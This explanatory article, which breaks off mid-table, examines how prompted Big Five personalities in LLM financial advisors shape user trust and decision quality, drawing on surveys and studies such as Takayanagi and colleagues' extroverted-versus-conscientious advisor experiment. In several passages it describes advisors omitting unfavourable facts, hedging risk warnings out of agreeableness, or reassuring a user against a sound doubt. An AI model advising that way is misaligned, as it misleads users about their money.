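# How an AI Advisor's Personality Affects Users' Trust and Financial Decisions

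## AI advisors, personality traits, trust and decision quality

An LLM advisor is a large language model that gives people advice in conversation. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write replies in ordinary language. People ask these models questions such as whether to buy a company's shares or how much of their savings to keep in cash. Whoever deploys the model can set the tone of its replies. One line in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the user's question, is enough to make it sound cheerful and outgoing or dry and careful.

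An AI advisor's personality may affect the quality of users' financial decisions. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, had people discuss stocks with an extroverted and a conscientious version of the same advisor. Participants were more eager to use the extroverted version, but their own stock rankings were closer to an expert's after they talked to the conscientious one. If this pattern holds generally, a company that tunes its advisor to please customers could be making those customers' decisions worse.

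### What an LLM advisor does

The advisor that Takayanagi and colleagues built works in two stages. In the first, called preference elicitation, it finds out what kind of investment the user wants. It works from a list of things to learn, such as which industries the user favours and how much risk is acceptable. After each answer, it checks whether anything on the list is missing and, if so, asks another question. Most people can say whether they like horror films, but a beginner may not know whether they prefer bonds or exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange), so the advisor has to explain as it asks.

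In the second stage, the user and the advisor discuss particular companies. The user asks about a company's business or recent results, and the advisor answers and relates the company to what the user said earlier. The user then makes the decision, and the advisor does not buy or sell anything.

A robo-advisor is an older kind of program. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisors, it usually starts with an online questionnaire about the customer's goals, time frame, income, other assets and tolerance for risk. It creates an investment portfolio from the answers and then manages it. Its recommendation depends on the information the questionnaire collects, and some questionnaires collect little.

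In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) distinguish advice-only systems, which leave the customer to choose and carry out the choice, from robo-advisors, which turn the customer's characteristics into a portfolio and may also trade and rebalance it (restore the planned mix after prices have moved). The EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, uses a broader definition in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*. There, "robo-advice" means any investment advice a client gets through an automated or semi-automated tool, so an LLM advisor could fall under it. The narrower meaning is more useful for thinking about personality, because a questionnaire and a portfolio leave little room for a tone of voice.

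Real products can be hard to classify. Since May 2026, some ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to link their bank and investment accounts, as OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. The model can read balances, transactions, investments and debts but cannot change anything in the accounts, so it is still an advisor in the sense above. OpenAI adds that it does not replace professional advice. Bank of America's assistant Erica, which had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, looks like an LLM advisor but is not one. Greubel and colleagues point out that it uses predefined responses, so the bank's writers determine its manner.

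### How many people ask AI about money

Greubel and colleagues cite a June 2026 survey of 836 UK retail investors, people who invest their own money. The research firm Opinium ran the survey, *AI and Investing*, with the Investment Association, the trade body of British fund managers. Of the investors surveyed, 54% had used AI for investment information and 43% would use it when choosing where to invest. Younger investors were much more likely to have used AI for investment information, with 78% of those aged 18 to 34 having done so, against 22% of those aged 55 and over.

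The 54% figure is broad, since "information related to investing" includes looking up what a bond is. When Opinium asked about particular uses, 12% mentioned checking their own decisions and 11% mentioned getting investment ideas. Even among investors, only a minority still use AI for actual advice.

It is even rarer among the general public. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, surveyed 5,026 consumers in April 2026 and found that 16% use AI for at least one personal finance task (*AI Consumer Research*). In the United States, a Gallup study found that 18% of people who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*). Only three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so this is about one adult in seven. Fortune's headline, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*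 (2026), rounds the 18% up and applies it to all Americans.

In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino mentions a much higher figure from a 2026 TD survey, in which more than half of respondents used AI to help manage their finances, up from 10% a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with Gallup's result, although "help manage" is a looser test than "sought guidance from". Even the low estimates describe a lot of people. On ChatGPT alone, OpenAI counts more than 200 million a month who ask about budgeting, investment and other money matters.

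Among investors who had used AI when they were starting out, 43% told Opinium they did so because it was free and 41% because it was quick and convenient. Opinium also found that 31% felt more comfortable asking AI than asking a person, which suggests that some users care how the conversation feels even before they receive advice.

### The Big Five

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five traits, which they call the Big Five. Each is a scale, and a person can stand anywhere on it:

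- Openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas. People low in it prefer the familiar.
- Conscientiousness is being orderly, thorough and dependable.
- Extroversion is being sociable, talkative and full of energy.
- Agreeableness is warmth and a wish to get along, sometimes to the point of not contradicting anyone.
- Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and to expect trouble.

For an LLM advisor, personality terms describe the text it writes. An advisor with high neuroticism writes sentences full of doubts and warnings, which researchers can count without settling whether the model is anxious.

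An imaginary company has paid a dividend (a cash payment to its shareholders) every year for twenty years, and its share price fell by 12% last year. An outgoing advisor might write, "You're going to like this one: twenty straight years of dividends, and not even last year's 12% drop in the share price could break the run!" A careful advisor might write, "The company has paid a dividend in each of the past twenty years, but its share price fell by 12% last year."

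Both sentences are true and contain the same facts. The first presents the fall as part of a success story, while the second leaves the reader thinking about the fall. In this mild case, only the style differs. An outgoing advisor might also leave out the fall, which would give the user less information for the decision.

### Trust, satisfaction, reliance and decision quality

Whether an advisor's personality "works" can mean several things, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

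Takayanagi and colleagues measured two kinds of stated trust, meaning trust that users report when asked, on seven-point scales. They measured emotional trust, or feeling comfortable relying on the advisor, with the statement "I feel content about relying on this advisor for my decisions." They measured trust in competence, or believing that the advisor knows its subject, with "The advisor has good knowledge of the stock." A user can easily believe that an advisor is knowledgeable without feeling comfortable relying on it. The FCA survey found a similar split in public trust in AI. In that survey, 57% trusted AI tools to explain things clearly, but only 16% trusted them to avoid giving misleading information.

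Satisfaction is a user's judgment of the whole experience. A user can be satisfied because the conversation was friendly and short, without having an opinion on whether the advice was right.

Reliance means acting on the advice, so a questionnaire can only approximate it. Takayanagi and colleagues also asked participants whether they were willing to use the advisor as an aid in choosing stocks, but a high rating did not commit them to doing so. People also use sources that they do not much trust. In the Gallup study that Kemp reports, just 3% of American adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. In Opinium's poll, 72% of the investors who had used AI to learn about investing trusted it as a source, so more than a quarter had used it without saying they trusted it.

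It is less clear how much people act on what they read. Among consumers in the FCA survey who had used AI when shopping for investments, 78% said they compared its advice with other sources and 18% said they followed its suggestion. A later survey suggests less caution. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that, of 666 Britons aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking of it, 38% thought it fine to base an investment decision on AI output alone. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people may misjudge what influenced them. A better test compares the choices of people who had the advice with those of similar people who did not.

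Decision quality is how close the user's choice comes to a benchmark the researchers set in advance. Takayanagi and colleagues used an expert's ranking of the stocks as their benchmark. Greubel and colleagues offered two index funds, one of which leaves the investor with more money whatever the market does. Their benchmark is more objective because it relies on arithmetic rather than an expert's judgment, but few real investment decisions have an option that is better in every case.

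The most important distinction is between reliance and decision quality. Users who follow an advisor more closely make better choices if its advice is good and worse ones if it is bad, so a personality that increases reliance does not by itself improve decisions.

### Why good advice depends on the investor

An expert's ranking of stocks has to be for a particular investor. A stock fund may be a sensible choice for a thirty-year-old with $20,000 saved for retirement, but a reckless one for someone who needs the same amount for tuition in six months.

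The word for this fit between an investment and a person is suitability. FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the particular customer. The broker has to consider the customer's age, finances, tax status, other investments, objectives and experience, and three further things that the tuition example turns on. The time horizon is how long the customer plans to invest to reach a goal. Liquidity needs are how far the customer may have to turn the investment into cash quickly without a serious loss. Risk tolerance is the customer's ability and willingness to lose some or all of the money in exchange for a chance of higher returns. Ability and willingness can differ, of course: the student may be happy to gamble and still have fees to pay. (A newer rule, Regulation Best Interest, now governs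 brokers' recommendations to ordinary retail customers, but it too starts from the investor's profile.)

FINRA also bars brokers from making assumptions about facts that a customer declines to give, and says they should clarify what the customer intends if the customer's objectives seem inconsistent. An LLM advisor faces the same problem when it elicits a user's preferences. If it misunderstands them, it can describe every company accurately and still steer the user to the wrong one. Users may also have less protection than they think. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but 44% of its younger respondents believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

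Suitability also explains why a later gain does not prove that the advice was good. Say an advisor tells the student to put the tuition money into a single biotechnology share that has a 60% chance of rising by half and a 40% chance of falling by half. Of every ten students given this advice, about six will come out ahead and may well recommend the advisor to their friends, while the other four will be unable to pay their fees. The advice was equally bad for all ten, because the advisor had the same information about each of them when it gave the advice. SEC staff guidance applies the same test to human advisers, judging advice by the facts and the investor's profile at the time it was given, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer.

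An advisor that praises every stock will look very good in a year when the market rises and very bad in a year when it falls, even if it says the same things. A study that compared an outgoing advisor with a careful one by their users' profits would therefore mostly measure how the market performed that year.

### From the prompt to the choice

An AI advisor's personality affects a user's financial decisions in steps. Somebody writes a personality prompt, which instructs the advisor to show high or low levels of certain traits. The prompt changes the wording of the advisor's replies and perhaps their content. The user forms an impression of the advisor from those replies and then makes a choice.

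An effect at one link of this chain may not carry over to the next. A prompt might add exclamation marks that users hardly notice, or users might like a cheerful advisor but buy what they would have bought anyway. Effects also tend to shrink from one link to the next. If half of all users notice a change in tone, and a fifth of those choose differently because of it, only one user in ten chooses differently. An experimenter needs far more participants to detect that difference in choices than to detect that users noticed the tone.

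What an advisor says can also affect a user's decision without changing the user's impression of the advisor. For example, if an outgoing advisor leaves out a company's debts, a user may rank the company too high but give the advisor the same trust rating as a careful advisor. A trust questionnaire would not show that the omission had led to a worse decision.

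## How a prompt gives a model a personality

A personality prompt is ordinary text that a developer usually puts in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. It doesn't change the model itself. Further training or altering a model's internal calculations can also change its personality, but most researchers can do neither with the best-known models because the companies that own them only let outsiders send text. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) cite a review of papers from CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction. Of the 153 papers from 2020 to 2024 that worked with large language models, 130 used closed GPT models.

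### Four ways to write the prompt

The simplest method is to name the traits. Hang Jiang, Xiajie Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *PersonaLLM*. One of their prompts begins "You are a character who is introverted, antagonistic, conscientious" ("antagonistic" stands for low agreeableness) and then adds emotional stability and openness. Each of the five traits is either high or low, which makes 32 possible characters. Takayanagi and colleagues used this method for their investment advisor. The method takes one sentence, but the model has to work out how an introverted financial advisor would write, and two models may do this differently.

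Another team, led by Guangyuan Jiang, used more detailed prompts in a method called P2 prompting (short for "personality prompting"). It starts with the name of a trait and adds words that psychologists associate with it. The model then expands those words into a short description of how such a person behaves, which becomes the prompt. For high extroversion, it might read, "You enjoy company and start conversations easily. In a group, you are often the first to speak." The team also wrote a questionnaire for language models, the Machine Personality Inventory, and found that more capable models answered it more consistently, according to the survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024).

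Both methods give a trait only two levels. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used nine. They used 104 adjectives and set the level with qualifiers, as in "a bit talkative", "very talkative" or "extremely talkative". They could set a single trait to any of the nine levels, but when they set several traits at once, they tested only the lowest and highest.

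Rahman and Desai wanted to control all five traits at once, including at a middle level. Their method, Trait Modulation Keys, gives the model two pieces of text for each trait. The first, the personality key, describes a character. For high agreeableness it begins, "You are trustful, kind, considerate, and warm." The second is a list of style cues, or instructions about wording. The cues for high agreeableness tell the model to thank and praise the user, to use phrases such as "happy to help", and to introduce suggestions with softeners like "You might consider". Each of the five traits has three levels, so the method uses 15 personality keys and 15 sets of style cues. Psychologists have plenty of adjectives for the ends of each trait but few for the middle, so Rahman and Desai based the medium keys on research about people whose behaviour is average or flexible.

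Spelling out the wording makes the prompt easier to inspect. Some of the cues affect more than politeness, because the agreeable model must avoid absolute statements and ask permission before correcting the user. These cues do little harm when a chatbot is planning a day trip to New York, as Rahman and Desai's was. But an investment advisor with the same cues might write that putting all one's savings into one share "could perhaps" be risky.

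### Checking that the prompt worked

Researchers usually check the model's personality by giving it a questionnaire written for people. The model rates statements such as "I am the life of the party" from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and the researchers average the ratings for each trait, after reversing those for statements that describe the trait's opposite. Hang Jiang and colleagues tested 320 characters this way and found large differences in the intended direction on all five traits.

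Researchers also check whether the assigned personality shows in the model's writing. Hang Jiang and colleagues asked each character for an 800-word personal story that did not mention its traits, then used a program called LIWC to count words in categories such as positive emotion. Word use varied with the assigned traits, in ways that partly matched human writing. GPT-4 matched the human patterns more closely than GPT-3.5, especially for conscientiousness and openness. Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) ran the same kind of story test with 62 word categories in *LLM Agents in Interaction*.

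Word counts can pick up differences that no reader would notice, so Hang Jiang and colleagues also asked human raters to judge the writer's personality from GPT-4's stories. For some traits, the raters were right up to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their judgments tracked extroversion best. But accuracy dropped significantly when the raters knew that an AI had written the stories. People who use an LLM advisor know they are reading an AI's writing, so the lower accuracy better indicates what they would notice. A personal story also leaves more room for personality than an answer about a company's dividend.

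Researchers also need to know whether a prompt changes the trait it targets more than it changes the others. If a prompt for extroversion also makes the model sound warmer, an experimenter could mistake an effect of agreeableness for one of extroversion. Rahman and Desai tested this by running all 243 combinations of their settings (three levels of five traits) on GPT-4o. In the full set, each level of one trait occurs equally often with each level of every other trait, so any link between the scores of two different traits must come from prompts affecting traits they don't target or from the model's own associations between traits.

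The model answered two questionnaires. Scores for the same trait had a correlation of 0.989 across the two, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Correlations between different traits averaged about 0.07 and reached at most 0.28, so there was only a little spillover. Of the 1,215 trait scores, 92.3% fell in the intended third of the scale. The 93 misses all came from medium settings, and none was off by more than half a point.

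### Why a questionnaire score does not prove a change in behaviour

All of those figures from Rahman and Desai describe answers to questionnaires. A financial advisor's users never see such answers, only explanations of topics such as bond funds.

*BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out a problem of circularity, which is that researchers often take the descriptions in their prompts from the same questionnaires they use for testing. A model told "You are the life of the party" will agree with that statement on the test because it only has to repeat the prompt. The paper adds that the statement makes no sense for a language model, which does not attend parties.

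Rahman and Desai used a second questionnaire, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because personality questionnaires resemble one another. They also gave GPT-4o questionnaires on other subjects. High agreeableness went with low scores for physical aggression (a correlation of −0.83), as it does in people, although it had almost no relation to anger (−0.03). This is better evidence that the model had a coherent character to draw on, though it is still evidence about how the model rates statements.

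Models are also highly sensitive to how a question is worded, according to *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), which concludes that scales built for stable human traits describe models poorly. Several groups have directly compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. One such paper, by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, cited in *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), uses the term "personality illusion" in its title for a dissociation between what models report about themselves and what they do. Earlier work summarised in Kao and Volkova's *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting* (2026) also found that chatbots' self-reported personality often differs from the impression users get in conversation.

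Kao and Volkova, citing Frisch and Giulianelli, note that the personality also tends to weaken over long conversations. A questionnaire at the start of a session would miss this, and an investment conversation is fairly long when the advisor first elicits the user's preferences and then discusses several companies. The most useful check for an advisor would be to show readers transcripts of real advice with the prompt hidden and see whether they can tell the versions apart.

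### High settings work better than low ones

Questionnaires are better evidence that a prompt has failed than that it has worked. If a model does not even describe itself as careless after a prompt for low conscientiousness, its advice is unlikely to be careless.

Kao and Volkova looked for such failures in six models. Their prompt was a single sentence, such as "You have Low Conscientiousness." They tested the high and low settings of each trait 100 times on each model, 6,000 runs in all, and gave the model a 50-item questionnaire in each run. A perfect score is 1 for a low setting and 5 for a high one.

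| Model | Low openness | Low conscientiousness | Low extroversion | Low agreeableness | Low neuroticism | Range of the five high settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 4.76–5.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.72 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 2.14 | 1.07 | 4.93–5.00 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.27 | 1.88 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 4.75–5.00 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.53 | 2.15 | 1.66 | 1.83 | 1.91 | 4.28–4.54 |
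| Mistral NeMo | 2.98 | 1.66 | 1.64 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 4.63–4.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.83 | 3.36 | 2.19 | 3.39 | 2.07 | 3.86–4.77 |

The high settings mostly worked, but the low settings had uneven effects. Three of them left Claude 3 Haiku above the midpoint of the scale. Its scores for low and high conscientiousness were 3.36 and 4.58, a gap of 1.2 points, while GPT-4o Mini's were 4 points apart. The same pair of prompts could therefore produce a much larger personality difference in one study than in another that used a different model.

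Results for individual statements show where the models failed to express the assigned trait. When prompted for low conscientiousness, Claude 3 Haiku missed the target every time on "Pay attention to details". When prompted for low agreeableness, Gemma 2 missed it every time on "Insult people", even though its overall score was close to perfect. Kao and Volkova interpret such results as a reversal of the intended trait, which is a little strong because they counted a neutral answer of 3 as a miss. A model that neither agreed nor disagreed would also have missed every time.

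Kao and Volkova attribute this to models falling back on socially desirable answers. The averages fit this explanation fairly well. Low extroversion and low neuroticism, which are hardly faults, came closest to the target, averaging about 1.5. Low agreeableness averaged 2.0 and low conscientiousness 1.9. Low openness, which the questionnaire partly measures with statements about vocabulary and quick understanding, averaged 2.6. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, had already found that prompts were not very effective at producing low conscientiousness.

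Prompting for a high level of a trait can also have no effect because the model already shows that trait strongly. Rahman and Desai gave GPT-4o a questionnaire 30 times with no personality prompt, and it scored the maximum of 5.00 for agreeableness every time. A prompt for high agreeableness can't raise that score, so any difference on this measure between an agreeable and a disagreeable GPT-4o has to come from the disagreeable one.

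Kao and Volkova published in 2026, but their six models were released between March 2024 and February 2025 and chosen partly for low cost and high speed. Newer models may well follow low settings more faithfully. Even with the older GPT-4o, Rahman and Desai's longer prompt matched the target in all 200 checks of their low profile. The failures seem to be specific to particular models and very short prompts, so experimenters need to check the exact combination of model and prompt they use.

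### Training and steering instead of prompting

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. Li and colleagues started with about 846,000 Facebook posts by people who had taken personality tests. They trained models to write like people high or low in each trait, then used these models to guide a larger one through 10,000 social scenarios. This produced BIG5-CHAT, a set of 100,000 dialogues, with 20,000 for each trait. They then fine-tuned two versions of Meta's Llama 3 using both supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the examples, and direct preference optimisation, which teaches it to favour one reply over another.

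Li and colleagues conclude that training works better than prompting, but the advantage on their questionnaires is small. In the larger model, prompting and training both averaged 4.9 for high settings on one questionnaire. For low settings, prompting averaged 1.4 and both kinds of training averaged 1.2. Results were mixed in the smaller model, where one kind of training did slightly worse than prompting on low settings. A company that already gets a score of 1.4 with a one-sentence prompt would need another reason to pay for training.

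The side effects may be such a reason. Li and colleagues gave the larger model a standard set of school mathematics problems, and it solved 80.6% of them when given no personality. The table shows how it did with some of the personalities.

| Personality | With a prompt | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness | 73.5% | 86.4% |
| Low conscientiousness | 32.6% | 81.7% |
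| High extroversion | 80.8% | 85.1% |
| Low extroversion | 33.5% | 86.7% |
| High neuroticism | 26.0% | 76.0% |
| Low neuroticism | 89.4% | 87.3% |

In three of these six cases, a prompt meant to change the model's personality reduced its correct answers by more than half. That would matter a great deal for an advisor that has to work out what a 1.5% annual fee costs over twenty years. Direct preference optimisation did not avoid the problem, since the model it trained for high neuroticism solved only 15.2% of the problems.

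These numbers are not a reliable measure of lost ability, though. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model scored 27.0% with no personality prompt and 60.0% with a prompt for high openness. The prompt is unlikely to have taught the model common sense. More probably, some prompts affected whether the model gave its answer in a form the scoring program could read. A model playing a character who says little may also skip the working that leads to the right answer. And Llama 3 dates from 2024, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current models. Developers should test an advisor's arithmetic with its personality prompt switched on.

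Steering leaves both the prompt and the training alone. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and steering adds something to them while the model is running. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, tried this on Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, among them Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. Then they had it answer other questions in character, recorded the activations, and looked for the direction in which these shifted as a trait score rose. To steer, they changed the activations *h* at each layer of the model by

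*h* → *h* + α*r*

where *r* is the direction for the trait and α is the strength of the push. A positive α should make the model more extroverted and a negative one less. Beyond a strength of 0.4 in either direction, the output turned into gibberish.

Within that range, steering changed the model's answers in a forced-choice test. Frising and Balcells asked the model to pick the five statements that suited it best from five extroverted and five introverted ones, and its picks moved from one set to the other as α changed. When they added a description of an extroverted character to the prompt, steering no longer had any observable effect. For this method at least, the prompt influenced the model more than steering its activations did. Steering also had little effect on open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer, although Frising and Balcells judged these by reading them, without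 a formal score. The method therefore changed the model's questionnaire answers while leaving the text a user would read much the same.

### The problem of bundled traits

An experiment can be hard to interpret even when its prompts work perfectly. Rahman and Desai's method can set each trait separately, but for their study of users they built only three chatbots, with all five traits low, all medium or all high (they used emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism). Users liked the medium one best, but because the five traits changed together, the result doesn't show which of them has to be medium.

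Suppose that each trait has its own effect on trust when it goes from low to high, and call the effects *b* with a letter for the trait. An experiment that compares the all-low chatbot with the all-high one can measure only their sum:

*b*<sub>O</sub> + *b*<sub>C</sub> + *b*<sub>E</sub> + *b*<sub>A</sub> + *b*<sub>ES</sub>

If trust rises by half a point, each of the five traits may have added a tenth of a point, or agreeableness may have added 1.5 points while extroversion took away 1. A designer trying to raise trust would make the chatbot more extroverted in the first case and less extroverted in the second. Recruiting more participants does not help tell these cases apart, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the traits' combined effect.

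Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment has the same difficulty. Its extroverted and conscientious profiles are each named for one trait but differ on all five, so the results can only be attributed to the whole combination of traits.

Rahman and Desai defend their choice of a uniform profile as more natural because the five traits tend to rise and fall together in people, though they acknowledge that these correlations are small to moderate. Their argument is good for a company choosing between a few complete characters, but it does not help explain why one character did better than another.

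Researchers can separate the effects of personality traits by randomly setting each one high or low, with equal odds and independently of the others. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, did this with P2 prompting for AI agents that made advertisements with 1,258 people. The five traits gave 32 possible agents, with only about 39 people for each. That was enough to estimate each trait's effect because every trait divided the whole sample roughly in half. For extroversion, they could compare about 630 people whose agent had a high setting with about 630 whose agent had a low one, and the other four traits were about equally mixed in both groups.

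Choosing the prompt for each trait by a separate coin toss lets researchers measure each prompt's effect separately. But if the prompt for low openness barely changes what the model writes, openness will seem not to matter even if it does. This design therefore needs the checks described above at least as much as a simpler one does.

### Investment approach and manner

A prompt that gives a financial advisor a personality can also change its approach to investing. A prompt for high openness might lead a model to write more imaginatively or to favour new and untested companies. Rahman and Desai's personality keys are meant to cover behaviour such as risk-taking as well as warmth, which makes sense for a character but is awkward for an experiment on investment advice. If users of the "open" advisor bought riskier shares, the reason could be its tone or its recommendations.

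Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Fund2Persona*, show that a prompt can specify an advisor's investment approach alone. They took 69 actively managed US share funds and had a model write a persona for each from its prospectus and holdings. The persona sets out what the fund's manager believes about investing, how they build a portfolio and trade, and how much risk they accept. One begins, "Sustainable dividend growth, not yield alone, drives my process." Another describes a manager who looks for large companies whose shares have been rising. The advisor's prompt labels this text a "decision lens" and gives no instructions about tone.

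To improve a persona, Park and colleagues had a model use it to predict how the fund's ten largest holdings would change, then compared the predictions with what the manager did. A holding's share of the fund can grow because its price rose, so they calculated what each share would have been if the manager hadn't traded, and counted only the difference from the actual share as the manager's decision. A second model then revised the persona based on the prediction errors. The whole process cost about 8 cents per fund.

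A model given a manager's finished persona predicted whether that manager would add to a holding, keep it or cut it with 44.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 33.8% with no persona and 39.3% with a persona from a random other fund. Assuming that the manager never traded gave 41.6%, and the gap between that and 44.1% could be chance. Still, the right persona did better than a random one, so the text contained some information about a particular manager's decisions.

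Park and colleagues then tested the personas as advisors to 50 simulated investors and used another model to judge the conversations. After five exchanges, the judge rated an advisor whose approach suited the investor above a generic advisor in 69% of comparisons, and above an advisor with a conflicting approach in 87%. When 15 people judged samples of the same conversations, their judgments matched the model's 78.7% of the time. The tests used GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are newer than the models in the personality studies.

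An experimenter could combine the two kinds of prompt to make four advisors, pairing a dividend or momentum approach with an outgoing or reserved manner. Comparing them would show whether users respond to an advisor's manner or to its investment approach. Park and colleagues varied only the approach, and no real investors took their advisors' advice.

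## The experiment that compared an extroverted and a conscientious investment advisor

Takayanagi and colleagues tested their LLM advisors on real people playing the role of investors, and presented the study in 2025 at SIGIR, a research conference on search and recommendation systems. They wanted to know whether an advisor can find out what an investor wants, whether tailored advice improves the investor's choices, and whether the advisor's personality affects those choices or the investor's opinion of it. The first two questions matter for the third because the extroverted and the conscientious advisor both tailored their advice, and the tailoring sometimes went badly wrong.

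### Participants and advisors

The paper reports 64 recruits, while the later poster by Takayanagi and colleagues reports 60 participants, all students from the UK and Japan. They earned £10 an hour. The advisors they talked to were four versions of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was small even by 2025 standards.

| Advisor | Uses the investor's preferences | Personality prompt | Participants compared it with |
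|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | None | Personalised |
| Personalised | Yes | None | Baseline |
| Extroverted | Yes | Extroverted profile | Conscientious |
| Conscientious | Yes | Conscientious profile | Extroverted |

Each participant tried two advisors in one of two sub-studies. About thirty people compared the baseline with the personalised advisor, and about thirty others compared the extroverted advisor with the conscientious one. Having the same person use both advisors helps because some people rate everything highly, which raises both advisors' ratings. The design is weaker for comparisons across the sub-studies because nobody used, for example, both the extroverted advisor and the plain personalised one.

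Each session began with a short training exercise. The participant then received an investor role, told the advisor what that investor wanted, discussed four stocks with it one at a time, ranked the stocks by how likely they were to buy each one, and filled in a questionnaire. They then repeated the process with the other advisor.

### The investors they played

Takayanagi and colleagues used role-play because free conversation is hard to compare. If thirty people talk to an advisor about thirty different sets of goals, a bad ranking may come from the advisor or from an unusually difficult set of goals. Role-play also gives the researchers a known answer to score against. With input from a financial expert, they wrote three investor profiles:

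- The growth-oriented healthcare enthusiast likes medical innovation and fast-growing companies, and takes measured risks.
- The conservative income seeker wants stable returns from well-established companies that pay regular dividends.
- The risk-taking value investor looks for undervalued companies with long-term potential, accepts short-term swings in price, and buys into cyclical industries, which do well in a boom and badly in a slump.

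Each profile has three specific preferences. The income seeker is Jason Matthews, a married 30-year-old with no children who works in IT at an insurance company. He prefers value stocks (shares that look cheap for what the company earns or owns), regular dividends, and defensive stocks, which hold up when the economy weakens.

Instead of seeing that list, participants read a story of 150 to 200 words, in which Jason is "a cautious planner" who likes companies that can get through a downturn. They had to work out for themselves how to answer the advisor's questions. This is a reasonable imitation of a beginner, who may know that they dislike losing money but not that the shares they want are called defensive. However, participants could also misread the story, which would be an error the advisor didn't cause.

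### From preferences to stocks

In the elicitation stage, the advisor tried to learn the investor's preferences, including industry, stock style, dividends and sensitivity to the wider market. The model then condensed the conversation into a profile of short sentences. Three of the advisors had this profile in their prompt for the second stage. The baseline advisor held the same kind of opening conversation but did not use the answers when it discussed the stocks.

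The advisor used the same profile for all four stocks, so a mistake in it could affect the whole ranking. For instance, if the profile wrongly recorded that Jason wanted fast growth, the advisor would assume this when discussing both Coca-Cola and Amazon.

Users discussed each stock with the advisor in a separate conversation. *FinPersona* (Takayanagi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), which describes a prototype of the same advisor, gives two reasons for this. Discussing one stock at a time lets researchers examine a user's decisions in finer detail, and it keeps the prompt short, since language models have trouble using very long ones.

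The prompt contained the company's monthly share prices for 2023, a summary of its business, and material from its last earnings call of that year, a meeting where executives discuss results with analysts and investors. A financial expert advised on what to include. Takayanagi and colleagues set the scenario on 30 December 2023 to avoid contamination, which occurs when a model has already learned the outcome from its training data. Every version of the advisor received the same company information, so neither personality had better facts.

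The advisor's job was to inform the user, not to promote any particular stock, but an accurate answer can still push a user in the wrong direction. In the paper's example conversation, a user who prefers stocks that can withstand economic swings worries that Amazon, as an online retailer, may be too sensitive to them. The advisor replies that Amazon's cloud computing business brings in a lot of revenue and suffers less from such swings. However, the expert who scored the stocks for Jason, an investor with this same preference, gave Amazon zero out of three, which is closer to the user's doubt than to the advisor's reassurance.

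### The two personality prompts

The extroverted advisor's profile was high in extroversion, agreeableness and openness, and low in conscientiousness and neuroticism. The conscientious advisor's profile reversed all five traits. As specified, the extroverted advisor was therefore also careless and calm, while the conscientious advisor was also reserved, disagreeable, conventional and anxious.

Takayanagi shared the study's web app, *UserStudyFinancialAdvisor*, under the name TTsamurai on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models and code. The personality descriptions are in two text files, "personality_ext" and "personality_int", of 275 and 235 bytes. Each can hold only a few dozen words, which fits the simple method *FinPersona* takes from Hang Jiang and colleagues, which is to name the traits. The "int" presumably stands for "introverted". If so, the developers' working name for the conscientious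 advisor referred to its introversion rather than its conscientiousness.

The app also has two sets of instructions for eliciting preferences, one with a personality and one without. An advisor with a personality therefore had it from its first question. The personality could affect the final ranking by changing how the advisor discussed the stocks or how well it found out what the investor wanted.

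According to the notes on the app's file history, the developers also randomised the order of the companies. This prevents one stock from always coming last, when participants are tired.

### Scoring a ranking

A financial expert gave each stock one point for each of the investor's three preferences it satisfied, then ranked the stocks by score to create a benchmark. For Jason, Coca-Cola scored three, Walmart two, JPMorgan Chase one and Amazon zero. The score measures whether a stock fits the investor and doesn't measure whether its price later rose. It also counts each preference equally, so a stock that pays no dividend loses one point even if the investor cares most about dividends.

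Takayanagi and colleagues compared the participant's ranking with the expert's using Spearman's rho. For each stock, take the difference *d* between its two ranks and square it. With *n* stocks and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose that a participant playing Jason puts Walmart first, Coca-Cola second, Amazon third and JPMorgan last.

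| Stock | Expert's rank | Participant's rank | Squared difference |
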